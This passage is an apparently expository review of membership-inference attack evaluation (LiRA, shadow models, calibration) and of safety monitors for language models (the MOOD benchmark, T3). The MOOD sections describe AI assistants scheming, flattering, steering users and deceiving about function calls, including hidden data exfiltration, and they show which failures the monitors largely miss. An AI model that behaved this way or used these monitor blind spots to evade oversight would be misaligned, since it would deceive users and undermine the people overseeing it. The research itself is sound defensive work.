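When Carlini and colleagues wrote their paper, most papers judged membership inference by accuracy or AUROC. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks that both have an accuracy of 50.05%. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, so it completely exposes some people. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given user, which makes it practically useless.

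"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" argues that a privacy breach can matter even if it doesn't affect the average person. An attack that reliably identifies a few patients in a medical dataset has succeeded, even if it learns nothing about the rest. False positives also do more harm than misses when someone uses membership inference to extract training data, since a miss only leaves some data unextracted. The paper therefore recommends plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes and reporting the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or 0.001%.

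The choice of metric reversed the order of existing attacks. On CIFAR-10, the single loss threshold had an accuracy of 59.4% and a TPR of 0.0% at a 0.1% FPR. An older attack that makes confident guesses only about outliers had an accuracy of 53.5% and a TPR of 2.2%. Online LiRA beat both, with an accuracy of 63.8% and a TPR of 8.4%. In another test, the attacker trained the shadow models on images from a different source than the target's training data. This lowered the TPR at low FPRs and made the AUROC much higher, which Carlini and colleagues could not explain.

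Unusual examples are often the easiest members to identify. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images from other sources to the CIFAR-10 training set and measured how far apart the two Gaussians were for each. The gap was larger for images from ImageNet than for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It was largest for CIFAR-10 images with random labels, since a model is unlikely to be confident in a wrong label unless it has memorised it.

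They preferred TPR and FPR to precision because the share of members in the population is often unknown. But anyone judging a particular positive result still needs an estimate of that share.

### More members found with a lower AUROC

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) re-evaluated LiRA with 256 models for each benchmark in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. Each model was trained on a random half of the dataset, so every example was a member for 128 models and a non-member for the other 128. Each model served once as the target, with the others as its shadow models.

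The baseline CIFAR-10 models follow Carlini and colleagues' training method. Their accuracy was 99.9% on training images and 93.6% on test images, and their average loss was 71 times as high on test images. The regularised models used more image augmentation, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small. These changes cut the loss ratio to 1.9 and raised test accuracy to 94.1%. A third group of models started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and reached 97.0% test accuracy. The next table gives AUROC first and the TPR at a 0.1% FPR second.

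| Attack | Baseline | Regularised | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online LiRA | 76.5%, 10.27% | 65.8%, 2.72% | 56.6%, 0.52% |
| Online, shared variance | 76.3%, 9.14% | 68.3%, 3.48% | 57.1%, 0.83% |
| Offline LiRA | 55.6%, 3.26% | 49.3%, 0.54% | 49.9%, 0.10% |
| Offline, shared variance | 56.6%, 4.54% | 49.0%, 1.48% | 50.0%, 0.25% |
| One global threshold | 60.0%, 0.10% | 56.2%, 0.11% | 53.1%, 0.11% |

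On the baseline models, the global threshold had a higher AUROC than offline LiRA, 60.0% against 55.6%. But at a 0.1% FPR, the global threshold's TPR was 0.10%, the same as random guessing, while offline LiRA's was 3.26%. Under the binormal model with equal standard deviations, an AUROC of 55.6% would give a TPR of 0.19% at that FPR. Like the wide detector in the worked example, offline LiRA gives a small group of members scores far above all the others.

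On the regularised models, offline LiRA with a shared variance had an AUROC of 49.0%, meaning that a random member outscored a random non-member slightly less than half the time. It still caught 1.48% of members at a 0.1% FPR, about fifteen times the chance rate. An auditor who looked only at AUROC would conclude that the attack did not work.

The gap between offline and online LiRA is also much larger here than in the original paper. On the baseline models, the offline TPR is less than a third of the online TPR. Ordinary training methods that improve accuracy reduce the online TPR by a factor of 3.8, or 20 with pretraining. Part of LiRA's original success therefore came from models that were far more confident on their training data than necessary.

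### Nominal and achieved false positive rates

In those results, as in most earlier work, the threshold comes from the target model's own scores and the true membership labels. A real attacker doesn't have these labels, so Jebreel and Sánchez also set each target's threshold from the other 255 models. They computed the threshold that would give the nominal FPR on each of those models and used the median.

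With target-based thresholds, every attack had an achieved FPR of zero at a nominal 0.001%, and so a precision of 100%. This had to happen because each CIFAR-10 model has about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of 25,000 is a quarter of an example, so the threshold must lie above every non-member. The results below use thresholds from other models at the same nominal FPR. The precision columns assume that 10% or 1% of the examples tested are members.

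| Models and attack | Achieved FPR (standard deviation) | TPR | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, online | 0.002% (0.003) | 3.99% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Regularised, online | 0.033% (0.466) | 0.22% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Regularised, online, shared variance | 0.002% (0.003) | 0.64% | 96.7% | 80.1% |
| Regularised, offline | 0.262% (4.138) | 0.29% | 73.3% | 55.2% |
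| Pretrained, online | 0.017% (0.045) | 0.08% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| Pretrained, offline | 0.026% (0.085) | 0.03% | 37.3% | 32.7% |

For online LiRA on the regularised models, the average achieved FPR was 33 times the nominal one, but hardly any of the 256 models were close to this average. The mean was 0.033% and the standard deviation was 0.466 points, which is possible only if at least one model had an FPR above 6%. That one model accounts for most of the average, and the others could all have been near 0.004%, or one false positive among 25,000 non-members. By the same arithmetic, the offline attack must have flagged about 66% of the non-members of one regularised model. One possible cause is that the target model was much more confident about all images than its shadow models, which would make every example look like a member.

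An attacker usually has one target and cannot know whether it is the exception. The attacker might notice a failure from the offline tail probabilities, since an attack that flags two-thirds of all examples at a nominal FPR of 0.001% has obviously failed, but an actual FPR of 0.03% would be harder to notice.

The precision figures are averages over target models, which makes them higher than the precision of all the alarms pooled together. Calculated from the average TPR and FPR, online LiRA's precision on the regularised models would be about 43% at 10% membership and 6% at 1%, instead of 90.9% and 66.5%. The effect is clearest in the last row, where the attack flagged members and non-members at almost the same rate. Its overall precision at 10% membership should therefore be about 10%, but the average over models is 37.3%. Presumably some models had only one or two flagged examples, which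 happened to be members, giving those models a precision of 100%.

At a nominal FPR of 0.1%, online LiRA had an actual FPR of 0.101% on the baseline models and 0.189% on the regularised ones. Its precision on the regularised models averaged 72.8% when 10% of the examples were members and 21.6% when 1% were. Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that a positive result often leaves room for plausible deniability, but they do not claim that this removes the privacy risk.

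### Which examples count as vulnerable

Developers might use LiRA to find the training examples most in need of protection. Jebreel and Sánchez tested whether it finds the same ones each time. They repeated the whole procedure twelve times, with different random seeds, on the regularised CIFAR-10 models. An example counted as vulnerable in a run if online LiRA identified it in at least one of the 128 models trained on it.

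At a nominal FPR of 0.001%, two runs shared an average of 954 vulnerable examples out of the 2,142 found by either. All twelve runs agreed on only 367 of the 4,833 examples that at least one run found, or 7.6%. At a nominal FPR of 0.1%, they agreed on 15.2%. Changing the architecture or the training method as well as the seed reduced the agreement further.

Ranking the examples gave steadier results than applying a threshold. Jebreel and Sánchez ranked each example by its median log-likelihood ratio over the models trained on it, minus the median over the models not trained on it. The rank correlation between runs averaged 83.5% over all 50,000 images. An image in the top 1% of one run but not of another was still in the other run's top 6% about 90% of the time. Taking the top 2.24% of each run gave 368 images common to all twelve runs, nearly the same number as the 0.001% threshold, but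 only 2,280 distinct images in total instead of 4,833.

LiRA can identify different examples when it is run with a different set of retrained models, so an example it finds in only one run may still be at real risk in the model a company has released. A developer who wants to protect the most exposed examples should therefore use the ranking and include a generous margin below the cutoff.

### One variance per example or one for all

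The attacker must estimate the mean separately for each example, but can estimate the variance either from that example's logits or from all examples together. A per-example variance estimate is noisy when there are few shadow models. Even if the logits are exactly Gaussian, a threshold set for an FPR of 0.1% gives an average FPR of 0.24% with 32 models not trained on the example, and 1.1% with eight. The errors also differ between examples, so they change how the examples are ranked as well as the FPR.

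A shared variance, by contrast, ignores real differences in spread between examples. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for half of the examples and 2 for the rest, the shared estimate is 1.46. At a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack then almost never flags a non-member from the first group but flags 1.2% of those from the second.

Carlini and colleagues found that the shared variance worked better with fewer than 64 shadow models, and separate variances with more. With 1,024 models, sharing the variance lowered the TPR at a 0.1% FPR from 8.4% to 7.9%. In Jebreel and Sánchez's results, the better choice also depended on regularisation. With 256 shadow models, separate variances worked better on the baseline models, but the shared variance worked better on the regularised ones. It also kept the achieved FPR at 0.002%, compared with 0.033% for separate variances. Since the advantage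 of separate variances was small even with 1,024 models, the shared variance seems the safer default for a well-regularised target.

### Shadow models from a limited pool

Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, identify a bias that more shadow models would not remove. Researchers usually draw all training sets from one fixed dataset, so the sets overlap and the models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. If each training set contains N of the N₊ available examples, sampling theory gives

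observed variance ≈ true variance × (1 − N/N₊)

With random halves, as in both evaluations above, the factor is 0.5 and the estimated standard deviation is 71% of the true one. The member and non-member Gaussians look narrower and easier to tell apart than they are. If an attack on one example had a true AUROC of 70%, it would appear to have 77%. If an attacker used such an estimate to set a threshold for an FPR of 0.1% against a model trained on fresh data, the actual FPR would be 1.4%.

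Those figures hold only if all the variation comes from the choice of training data. Some of it comes from random initialisation and the order of training, which a limited pool does not reduce. Jälkö and colleagues therefore propose two corrections. The first simply divides the whole variance by the factor. The second involves training models at two or more values of N/N₊ to separate the two sources of variation. On a dataset of tissue images, the first correction brought the average AUROC close to the one they measured with a much larger population. On Adult, a table of census records, it overcorrected when N/N₊ was large, and the second came closer.

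They also object to using one threshold for the likelihood ratios of all examples. In the example above, flagging every ratio over 5 gives an FPR of 0.8% for the cat and 0.03% for the dog. The overall FPR is the average of these rates, so the rates for different people can vary widely even when the overall FPR is 0.1%. The offline score avoids this problem because subtracting μ_out and dividing by σ_out gives every example the same benign distribution, a standard Gaussian. One threshold then gives everyone the same FPR, provided that the Gaussian fits.

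Jälkö and colleagues recommend this conversion even when the evaluator has models trained on the example. The evaluator then uses those models only to determine whether members score higher or lower. They compared pooling the likelihood ratios and pooling the converted scores against a reference that used 4,096 models and a separate threshold for each example. At a 1% FPR, pooling the likelihood ratios overstated the average TPR, while pooling the converted scores came close to the reference with as few as 64 models. The conversion loses some detection power when the two standard deviations differ, because it doesn't use the full likelihood ratio.

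Even a correct average true positive rate (TPR) can hide the people most at risk. Jälkö and colleagues cite a result from *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* in which the TPR at a 0.1% false positive rate averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for individual examples.

### Calibration without shadow models

Jebreel and Sánchez took about 29 hours to train 256 CIFAR-10 models, compared with seven minutes for one, and the same procedure would take too much compute for a large language model. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, keep the Gaussian of offline LiRA but fit it to the target model's scores on many images similar to the one being tested and absent from the training data, rather than to many models' scores on one image. They find these neighbours in the test set or generate them with Stable Diffusion.

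The neighbours must be similar enough to the original image to be about as difficult, but they must not be near copies. If the model has memorised the original, it will also be unusually confident about near copies, which raises the benign mean and makes the member harder to detect. Rita and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring the neighbours with an early snapshot of the model, saved before it had memorised much. Developers can do this with their own models, but outside attackers seldom have such snapshots.

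The table gives the TPR at a 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10 for the best version of their method. RelaxLoss is a training method meant to reduce leakage. DP-SGD limits each example's influence and adds noise, which gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

| Training method | One global threshold | Neighbours | Offline LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
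| DP-SGD | 0.65% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

These rates are much higher than in the other evaluations because Rita and colleagues tested only images to which they had given wrong labels. A model that has not seen such an image gives the wrong label a very low probability, so even a global threshold catches many members. The comparison between columns is more informative. Using the neighbours recovers much of LiRA's advantage over the global threshold on ordinary models, but little of it under DP-SGD. The results are also somewhat optimistic because Rita and colleagues report the best of 36 image-generator settings and choose the snapshot that reveals the most, and both choices require knowing which images are members.

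In LiRA, the standard deviation measures how much retraining changes the confidence in one image, while here it measures how much confidence differs between similar images. The two need not be equal, so the tail probability is better treated as a score than as a false positive rate.

In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) predict LiRA's TPR from a model's losses on the training and test data. This takes less computation than running LiRA, and it suits developers who only need to know how vulnerable a model is overall. In image classifiers, many non-members have a high loss but hardly any members do, because training has moved the difficult members to a low loss. LiRA identifies these difficult members best. The one strength of a global threshold is that it can confidently recognise non-members, and the share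 it recognises therefore indicates how many members LiRA would find.

Across ten types of image classifier and four datasets, this share predicted online LiRA's TPR at a 0.1% FPR with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. For five GPT-2 language models, whose losses had no such tail, the AUROC of the global threshold was the better predictor, with a typical error of 1.8 points. An error of 3.6 points is small enough to recognise a badly overfitted model, but it is larger than the 2.7% TPR that Jebreel and Sánchez measured on their regularised models, so the method could not reliably rank models that are already well trained.

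## Language-model monitors: detecting unfamiliar failures at a 1% false positive rate

Companies that deploy language models often run a second model, called a guard model, which reads each conversation and flags unsafe ones. A guard model is trained on safe and unsafe examples, so it may miss kinds of failure that its developers did not foresee. An OOD detector fitted only to safe conversations might catch some of these failures because it flags anything unfamiliar.

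Existing guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because they were trained on huge safety datasets, and outside researchers can rarely be sure that a failure is new to them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors on a restricted dataset and testing them on failures they left out. They call the benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

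### Seven failures left out of training

The guard models learn from 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues took the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. One language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second judged how harmful each response was. The test data are a further 2,160 safe and 784 unsafe conversations of the same kind.

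The seven new failures have test sets of 583 to 2,203 conversations each. In four sets, the prompts are unlike those in training. One set contains jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for example by encoding it. In two more, the assistant can call software functions and deceives the user about them. It either claims success when a function failed or does not exist, or makes calls it does not mention, such as emailing the user's data to someone else. The fourth contains programs with security holes.

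In the other three sets, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, and only the responses are unusual. The assistant plans to harm the user without being detected (scheming), flatters the user extravagantly (sycophancy), or subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour (controlling).

To check that these failures were absent from training, Feng and colleagues had a language-model judge look for them in samples of the training data. It found six of them in fewer than 3% of the guard model's training conversations, but found "controlling" in 7.8%. They attribute most of these matches to the judge's mistakes. The guard model detects "controlling" best, and if many of the matches for it are real, that failure is not entirely new to the model.

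The internet text used in the underlying models' original training probably included descriptions of all seven failures. Feng and colleagues accept this because they believe models learn which behaviour is safe mostly from later training.

### Perplexity and distance

The first OOD score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Feng and colleagues train a copy of the base model to predict safe conversations one token at a time. If the model gives the t-th of T tokens the probability pₜ, the usual definition is

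perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln pₜ )

A text in which every token has a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2. Because perplexity is based on an average over all tokens, a few very unlikely tokens can raise it less than many slightly unlikely ones. In a 200-token conversation, lowering five probabilities from 50% to 0.1% raises the perplexity only from 2 to 2.3, while lowering 60 of them to 10% raises it to 3.2. Feng and colleagues saw this pattern in individual conversations, where flattery made many tokens unlikely and a deceptive function call affected only a few.

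The second score is the Mahalanobis distance. Feng and colleagues fit one multivariate Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of each safe training conversation. The guard model's classifier reads the same token, so the activations there should summarise the whole conversation.

This choice of activations accounts for most of the benefit. For Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, the guard model alone had an average TPR of 38.8% at a 1% FPR, and adding the distance raised this to 44.8%. With activations from the original model, or averages and maximums over all tokens, the TPR was between 39.3% and 40.6%. These comparisons use the failures that were meant to be unseen, so if they guided the choice of activations, 44.8% is somewhat optimistic.

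Feng and colleagues do not test whether the activations are Gaussian. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 activations per token in its final layer, so if they were Gaussian, nearly all safe conversations should have distances between 58 and 62. The paper mentions typical distances of 50 to 100, but it does not separate them by model or by whether the conversations were safe, so this range is not a proper check. As with image features, a poor fit could rank conversations in the wrong order.

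### Choosing the weight without new failures

The combined monitor adds the two kinds of score:

S = S_guard + λ · S_OOD

The weight λ is necessary because the guard model's raw outputs are much smaller than the distances. A larger λ gives unfamiliarity more weight, and Feng and colleagues choose the largest value that does not reduce the TPR on the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation at a 1% FPR. To combine perplexity and distance, they normalise both and use the average as S_OOD.

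This rule needs labelled unsafe conversations, but no examples of the seven new failures. It also guarantees that the combined monitor does at least as well as the guard model on the 784 familiar unsafe conversations, because the same conversations determine λ. The combined monitor could do slightly worse than the guard model on a fresh sample.

A weighted sum doesn't flag every conversation that is either unsafe or unfamiliar. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a conversation's distance is 20 above normal, which adds 2 to its score. This flags the conversation if the guard model's output was 1 below the threshold, but not if it was 5 below. The monitor can therefore miss a harmful conversation that the OOD detector finds unfamiliar, if the guard model wrongly gives it a very low score.

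### Results for Gemma 2 9B

The table gives true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate. Feng and colleagues' published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. The last row is an average calculated from their figures without those conversations.

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
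| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden function calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| False claims about functions | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
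| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The OOD scores helped most with jailbreaks and scheming, which the guard model already detected fairly often. All four monitors missed nearly all the insecure code and deception about functions. Perplexity made hidden function calls harder to detect, perhaps because most tokens in these conversations are easy to predict.

Two other approaches did worse. Taking the highest score from five guard models averaged 37.1%, slightly below a single guard model, because the five models' outputs were highly correlated. Feng and colleagues also asked general-purpose models to rate from 0 to 100 how well each conversation followed a set of safety rules. This monitor averaged 18.2% with Gemma 2 9B and 0.0% with the other five base models. The researchers explain that the models occasionally gave safe conversations very bad ratings,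 which forced the threshold to an extreme value. If more than 1% of safe conversations receive the worst possible rating, no threshold can flag anything without exceeding a 1% FPR, even if the ratings have a good AUROC.

The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* lists nine results dated 18 May 2026, all for methods from the original study. It ranks the Mahalanobis monitor (46.7%) ahead of the one that also uses perplexity (46.5%). This reverses the order above, mainly because the leaderboard gives the Mahalanobis monitor a TPR of 17.4% for false claims about functions, instead of 2.7%. Neither source explains the discrepancy. The difference between the two monitors is therefore too small to favor either.

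### Why a new failure can look familiar

To see why the distance worked better on some failures than others, Feng and colleagues took a guard model based on Qwen2.5 32B, a larger model from Alibaba, and plotted its activations along their main directions of variation. The familiar conversations fell mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Examples of sycophancy and controlling behavior fell near that line, while examples of insecure code and deception about functions lay far from it.

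Their explanation is that a model can discard distinctions it does not need for its training task. A guard model has to distinguish safe from unsafe, so it may represent extreme flattery, which it has never seen, much like ordinary harmful answers. A detector that uses the guard model's activations then has little evidence that the input is unfamiliar.

They also report that the distance helped most on the failures farthest from the line, but this is true only of relative gains. For insecure code, the TPR rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase. In percentage points, the largest gains were on jailbreaks (22 points) and scheming (19 points), while insecure code and the two function-calling sets gained 0.4 to 3.2 points. The plot may be a poor guide to where the distance helps because it shows the directions with the most variation, which the Mahalanobis distance weights least.

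### Larger models and more varied training data

With Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model combined with both OOD scores had an average TPR of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model on its own. Feng and colleagues conclude that OOD detection can help more than a twentyfold increase in size. The result depends heavily on scheming, where the small combined monitor caught 43.3% of cases and the large guard model caught 24.8%. The large guard model did better on controlling, catching 86.3% of cases compared with 74.2%.

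The comparison does not hold for Gemma 2, where the smallest combined monitor, with 2 billion parameters, averaged 34.8% and the guard model with 27 billion averaged 40.4%. Increasing the size from 9 to 27 billion parameters also lowered the combined monitor's average from 45.7% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest Gemma model needed different training settings. Both model families date from 2024, so these trends may not apply to newer models.

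Another way to prepare for unknown failures is to train on a wider range of known ones. For each of the seven failures, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six. With Gemma 2 9B, this raised the TPR on scheming from 37.1% to 81.6%, and on hidden function calls from 2.8% to 40.7%. The TPR on insecure code was still only 1.9%. The average over the seven was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the two OOD scores.

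Some of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets, such as the two kinds of deception about functions. To account for them, Feng and colleagues also trained six guard models, each with one additional failure in its training data, and counted a conversation as detected if any of the six flagged it. For most failures, this did about as well as the single model trained on all six, so they conclude that varied training data does not reliably help. But each of the six models had its own 1% threshold, so together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations. The single model often matched them while flagging only 1%, so the case for varied training data is stronger than they suggest.

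### A threshold that depends on 22 conversations

Feng and colleagues set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on the 2,160 safe test conversations, so about 22 of these lie above it and the FPR on this set is 1% by construction. On new safe conversations of the same kind, the FPR would usually be between about 0.6% and 1.5%. Feng and colleagues also chose λ using the same safe conversations, so none remain for an independent check.

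An error of this size matters because the TPR changes quickly with the threshold. The next table gives the average TPR at three FPRs. The average includes familiar unsafe conversations.

| Monitor, Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% FPR | 1% FPR | 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| With perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| With Mahalanobis | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| With both | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

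Two of the figures at a 1% FPR are lower than in the main results, where the Mahalanobis monitor averaged 44.8% and the monitor with both scores averaged 45.7%. Feng and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The best method differs at each FPR. The Mahalanobis distance adds 12 points to the guard model's average at a 2% FPR, but only about one point at 0.5%. One possible reason is that a few safe conversations have very large distances, so a strict threshold has to lie above them. Another is that λ was optimised for a 1% FPR. Only about 11 safe conversations determine the threshold at 0.5%, and two would determine it at 0.1%, so this benchmark has too few to show whether OOD scores help at much lower FPRs.

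If 100 of a million conversations are failures, as in the worked example, and the seven kinds of failure are equally common, the guard model would catch about 31 failures at a 1% FPR and the monitor with both OOD scores would catch about 39. Each would also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

### Unfamiliar but safe

A harmless conversation can be unlike the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore the wrong goal for a monitor, and that researchers should judge monitors by how many of the main system's errors they catch. MOOD partly follows this advice by measuring the TPR on harmful conversations only. But it measures its 1% FPR only on familiar safe conversations, so it leaves out the false alarms an OOD detector is most likely to cause.

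Feng and colleagues measured these separately by machine-translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili and keeping the thresholds unchanged.

| Monitor, Gemma 2 9B | FPR on safe Swahili conversations |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili conversations | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis monitor flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili but fewer than 2% of conversations with insecure code. The guard model flagged 0.0% of the harmless Swahili conversations, which is not necessarily a good sign, since a model that could not read Swahili might also flag nothing. Harmful Swahili conversations would test whether the guard model can recognize harm in that language, but MOOD does not include a set of them.

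Feng and colleagues reply that developers can check harmless anomalies and add them to the training data. When they added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian, the false positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, while the average true positive rate on the original failures stayed at 44.8%.

It may seem odd that 20 conversations can change a Gaussian fitted to tens of thousands. They hardly move its mean, but they can widen it considerably in one direction. Suppose there are 40,000 safe conversations with a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 80 standard deviations out in that direction. Each then has 6,400 added to its squared distance. Including 20 of them raises the variance to

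1 + 20 · 6,400 / 40,000 = 4.2

and cuts the addition to 6,400 / 4.2, or about 1,520.

The wider Gaussian also makes harmful Swahili conversations look more normal, and testing on the original failures doesn't measure how many of these conversations the monitor would now miss. Developers would have to repeat the process for other languages and topics, and until they did, nearly every user in a new group might trigger an alarm. After the correction, the false positive rate on Swahili was still more than seven times the nominal 1%.

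### Near-perfect AUROC from safe text alone

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with T3, a detector that learns only from safe text. T3 uses three existing models that turn a text into a vector, or embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each model, it calculates four features. Two measure whether, and how often, the new text falls within the neighbourhoods of safe reference texts. For the other two, T3 draws a neighbourhood around the new text, reaching as far as its k-th nearest neighbour in the test batch, and measures whether any reference texts fall inside and how many do. It then fits a model to the twelve resulting numbers, either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the safe examples.

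Ganguly and colleagues define their FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when T3 catches 95% of harmful ones. Their figures fit the opposite convention, in which safe prompts are the positive class and the FPR is the share of harmful prompts accepted as safe. In one test, with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, they report 4.35%, which is 2 of the 46 harmful prompts and doesn't match any whole number of the 250 safe ones. In another, with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts, they report 22.17%, which is 133 of the 600 harmful prompts and doesn't match any whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. Several weak detectors in the second test also have an F1 score of 83.33%, the same as a detector that calls every prompt safe would get under this convention.

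The figures therefore appear to be the share of harmful texts that T3 misses at a 5% FPR. The table uses this interpretation to convert the figures for the support vector version to TPRs.

| Test set | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of personnel policies | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 96.8% | 82.8% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 95.8% | 82.7% |
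| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 54.6% |
| HarmBench | 81.0% | 41.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 75.9% | 32.0% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 12.4% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 12.4% |

The near-perfect results come from toxic posts and policy violations. The last six sets contain harmful requests, and T3 caught only about one in eight on two of them. If this reading is right, the claim of up to 40 times fewer false positives also refers to fewer missed harmful texts.

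Two of T3's features depend on the other texts in the test batch. If an evaluation scores the harmful texts in a separate batch, these features can differ from those of benign texts because of the batch's size and variety, regardless of any single text. A monitor that judges one prompt at a time would have no such batch. In a test on four datasets, T3 missed at most 1.6% of harmful texts at a 5% FPR with all four features, but between 21% and 35% without the two that depend on the batch. AUROC changed much less, falling from at least 99.7% to between 94.9% and 96.7%.

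Ganguly and colleagues also tested the plain Mahalanobis distance on embeddings. Its AUROC ranged from 62% to 73% on six sets of toxic text, and from 22% to 54% on the six sets of harmful requests. On five of those six, harmful requests were usually closer to the mean than safe ones, which is plausible for short, conventional instructions that are unusual only in what they ask for.

T3's results are not comparable with those on MOOD. T3 mostly had to distinguish ordinary instructions from posts or requests collected elsewhere, which can differ in topic, length and style as well as harm. In three of MOOD's sets, the prompts come from the same source as the safe prompts, and the monitor has to detect the problem in the response. MOOD also restricts what monitors may learn from, while T3 uses ready-made embedding models. However, MOOD's guard models are trained on unsafe conversations, and T3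 is not. The metrics also differ, since Ganguly and colleagues report no detection rate at a 1% FPR and Feng and colleagues report no AUROC.

The T3 test most similar to MOOD's task used HH-RLHF, the source of MOOD's prompts. Ganguly and colleagues treated the responses that human raters preferred as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method they tried had an AUROC of about 50%. The two responses to a prompt were often nearly identical, and many of the responses labeled safe contained profanity. MOOD replaces both the responses and the labels, so T3 might do better on MOOD. For cases near the boundary, Ganguly and colleagues suggest adding a second system that reasons about the user's intent.
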